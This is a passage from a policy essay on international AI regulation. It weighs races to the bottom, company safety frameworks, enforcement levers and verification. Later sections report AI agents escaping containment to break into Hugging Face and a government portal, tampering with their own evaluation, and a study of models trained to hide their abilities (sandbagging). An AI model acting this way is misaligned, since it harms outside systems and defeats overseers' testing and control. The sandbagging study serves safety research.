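Other results are mixed. A research review from CEPR, a network of economists, covers one study that attributes about 32 percent of the growth of American affiliates in developing and transition economies between 1999 and 2003 to weakening environmental policy there. Several other studies it covers found little or no effect, and the review concludes that dirty industry has not moved to poor countries on a scale that raises concern.

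The likely reason is that compliance cost too little to make most firms move their plants. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* cites American figures for 2005, when the average factory spent 0.4 percent of its turnover on meeting environmental rules. Paper, steel and oil refining spent about 1 percent.

### Loosening and delay in AI rules

The reporting duties in American state laws probably cost a large AI developer a smaller share of its revenue than pollution rules cost a refinery. On this evidence, the reporting duties shouldn't drive developers away. But governments may loosen rules because they fear losing a race, whatever the rules cost, and several have loosened or delayed AI rules since 2025.

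The clearest case of undercutting is the United States, where the government removed a safety duty and gave competition as the reason. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report their largest training runs to the government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, which described the earlier policies as barriers to American innovation and set the goal of AI dominance.

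The European cases are less clear. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Technology companies had lobbied against the directive, but the Commission's official reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses also pressed for the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties, but there was a practical case for it because the standards were late. In 2025 Britain delayed a planned law on the most powerful models, and newspapers reported that ministers wanted to stay aligned with Washington.

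It is less clear whether these moves amount to a race to the bottom. Bank regulators came close to admitting to one when Britain and the EU delayed their trading rules because the United States was late with its own. For AI, the timing fits and business leaders made the competitive argument, but European officials have also given other reasons for the changes. Some rules also got stricter over the same period. The EU began applying its duties on general-purpose models in August 2025 and kept them, and three American states passed frontier laws while the White House was trying to stop them.

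Companies have been more open about matching their rivals. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) singles out this clause, but other companies had similar ones. Anthropic's policy in 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

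Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. This may be true, but any player in a prisoner's dilemma could use the same argument to justify not cooperating.

After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival without the monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work with the same chips. That is a much larger handicap than the 1 percent that refineries paid.

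### Restraint by the developers

Events in the second half of 2026 were also evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. More than 1,200 employees of the leading developers, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

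At the end of November, Anthropic said it would delay its next training plans by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a California effect with job candidates in place of car buyers. However, Amodei is describing his own company's good influence, and he concedes that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real".

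OpenAI published a proposal for industry-wide limits a few hours after Amodei's essay. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, and said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Many people assume the real motive is commercial. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) takes its title from a user who hoped Google would crush both companies, and quotes another who thinks they want federal protection before they have to compete with Google, open models or China.

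Skepticism is reasonable here, as it is about complaints of overregulation, because a leading company can gain from a freeze just as a company in a strict country can gain from a delay. The pauses are better evidence than the essays because they cost the companies money, but they were short and the companies could end them at any time.

### Have companies moved?

Tshilidzi Marwala warned that developers might relocate to escape safety audits, but there still seems to be no example of this. The American laws on frontier models were a natural test, since most of the leading developers were based in California when the state passed SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their headquarters there. Leaving would have gained them little, because the duties don't depend on where a company is headquartered.

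Companies have kept products out of strict markets. Meta's license for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, denied companies based in the EU the right to use them. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for similar decisions since 2024, chiefly a dispute with privacy authorities over training on Europeans' posts. In the autumn of 2025, Apple withheld a live translation feature for its earphones from European users, citing EU competition law, but released it in Europe a few months later.

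These effects are documented, and they are a drawback of local extensions. But the companies blamed privacy and competition law, not AI safety rules. A company that announces a delay also wants voters to be annoyed with the regulator, so it may have other reasons for the delay. Holding back a product is also a different problem from undercutting, because Europeans got some products late but no country gained a laboratory as a result.

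The pollution studies may therefore be a good guide to AI rules that burden companies lightly and a poor one to rules that burden them heavily. A duty to publish a safety framework resembles a duty to install chimney filters. A duty to stop training for three months has no close parallel in that research, because a steelmaker that installs filters doesn't fear that a rival will meanwhile make steelmaking obsolete. Governments may also fear that a rival will pull ahead while they hold back. Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, thinks restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too (*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, 2026). Wagman would make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is in each side's interest.

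### Five levers compared

The regimes in the earlier sections offer five ways of making defiance costly.

| Lever | Who applies it | What defiance costs | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | The country of sale | Sales in that market | Pulled car standards up; American beef producers gave up European sales and kept using hormones |
| Retaliation | A government that objects to another's rule | Duties or taxes on the other country's firms | The EU bore duties for years and kept its hormone ban; the threat of an American tax helped win American groups an exemption from the minimum tax |
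| Peer grading | Fellow regulators | Embarrassment, and questions from investors | Many Basel members fixed details during reviews; the EU kept the exemptions it valued most |
| Collection by others | Other countries where the company operates | The company pays anyway, and the lax government loses the revenue | About 50 jurisdictions adopted a domestic top-up tax; American groups escaped the cross-border rules |
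| Certification | A regulator, a club of countries or a private certifier | Whatever the certificate gives access to | Mexico's aviation regulator regained its American rating after 28 months; a certifier missed the PIP breast implant fraud for a decade |

Peer grading looks like the weakest enforcement tool, but it can trigger a stronger one, as when banks act on the Financial Action Task Force's lists. Certification also has no force of its own. Mexico's airlines, for example, cared about the rating because of their American routes.

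A top-up tax also raises revenue for the country that enforces it, whereas blocking an AI model deprives the enforcing country's own firms of that model. A testing fee might partly offset this loss.

No enforcement method has worked well against a large power that cared enough to resist. This matters more for AI than for most fields because the countries most able to resist are home to the leading developers.

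Market access also enforces some duties better than others. Suppose a developer earns 100 million a year in profit from a country that requires safety tests costing 50 million. The developer will run the tests. If the country also forbids releasing the model anywhere until the tests are finished, and the delay costs 300 million worldwide, the developer will leave that country instead. A group of countries worth a billion a year in profit could enforce the same rule. A single medium-sized market can therefore get a model tested before it is released there, but it can't delay the release elsewhere.

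### Harm without a sale

Threatening to close a market works when a developer has something to sell there. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 some of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents did this during OpenAI's own work, so a rule that applied only when a model went on sale would have come too late. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) mentions another OpenAI agent that got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal.

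A country could still use market access against such risks if it attached the condition to the company and not only to the model. Drug regulators can already refuse pills from a factory that fails an inspection, even if the pills would pass a laboratory test. The equivalent for AI would be to admit a developer's products only if it runs its laboratories safely. That would require inspectors inside the company, and governments would have to agree that they may ask for such access.

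Amodei's most unusual proposal would need such inspectors. He worries about a loop in which each new model could build the next without people understanding the process, so he proposes a legal waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

If a company could produce a better model every 30 days, working on one at a time, it could produce about 12 in a year. Adding a 14-day wait for each model would cut this to about 8, and a 60- to 90-day wait would cut it to 3 or 4. Customers couldn't tell whether the company had kept to the wait, because the finished model would look the same either way.

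Theft is even harder to police, because the thief may never sell anything. A government can only act beforehand, by making developers protect their model weights and checking that they do. Open release is also harder to police, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. But many companies that give models away sell something else, such as cloud computing or advertising, so the government of a large market has some leverage over them before the release.

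### What an inspector can check

Governments can already verify compliance with some duties by checking documents. The state laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. An official can check whether a company published its framework on time and whether a release report covers what the law requires. Marwala of the United Nations University would extend this approach by making market access conditional on "governance passports", auditable records of how developers trained, tested and monitored a model. But a complete record can still be wrong, and officials have no report to check if a company doesn't disclose an incident.

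In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside organizations work inside the company, including METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic also has evaluators on site. These arrangements are a large improvement on PIP's certifier, which announced its visits in advance. But the assessors are there at the companies' invitation, which a company could withdraw, whereas auditors licensed under a law would have a right to stay.

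Large training runs are the one part of AI development that a foreign government has some chance of noticing from outside. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or some 32,000 chips working for three months. A company can't hide a purchase of that size from its supplier, and a data center with that many chips uses as much electricity as a town.

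The supply chain for advanced chips is also narrow. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Nvidia, a US company, designs the majority of the ones used for AI. The Dutch, Taiwanese and US governments could track where large batches go. Anthropic, which campaigns for keeping advanced chips from China, describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. But China is building its own chip industry, and export controls give it good reason to do so faster, so tracking will work less well there over time.

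Inspectors also learn little about how chips are used by counting them, since the same data center can train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can calculate the most training it could have done, which helps show that a small site isn't a large one. But the inspector can't tell from the count whether a run included a dangerous experiment, and dangerous experiments on an existing model may need far less computing power than training that model did.

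Governments are only starting to build better tools for verification. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways for the two countries to verify each other's conduct, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. Its focus on preparation suggests that little of this exists yet.

### What tests can't yet show

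Even with full access, an evaluator may have trouble determining what a model can do. In 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and several partner groups ran a contest to test whether auditors could catch a model that was hiding its abilities. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions, and the other team had to identify which ones did.

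It couldn't do so reliably. Some of the doctored models imitated a weaker model so well that their answers didn't reveal the deception. Briefly training a suspect model on a correct solution to the task brought out the hidden ability every time, but it sometimes improved the undoctored models too, so the auditors still couldn't be sure which was which. People had made the models in this contest underperform, and a model that had learned to do so by itself might be easier or harder to detect.

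The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish between a test and real use. The Hugging Face incident suggests a further problem. Wagman notes that the agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, and a test that a model can tamper with isn't much use for enforcing a rule.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same month, argues that developers should write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It models these documents on the "safety cases" used in aviation and nuclear power,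 in which an operator has to argue from evidence that a system is safe. But OpenAI treats that level of rigor as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge in complex ways as models improve.

An airliner's wing has a known breaking load, so a regulator can set a safety margin and test for it. Nobody can yet give a comparable number for the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. Governments that want an enforceable rule now would have to base it mostly on companies' conduct, such as how much time and what access they gave testers and whether they waited for the results.

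Companies' own proposals have the same gap. OpenAI wants the industry's first shared check to cover how well people can monitor a model. That is a sensible place to start because other safeguards depend on it, but OpenAI has left open at what level the check would apply and what a developer would have to show to pass. Until someone settles those questions, an inspector could confirm that a developer had run the check but not that its model had passed.
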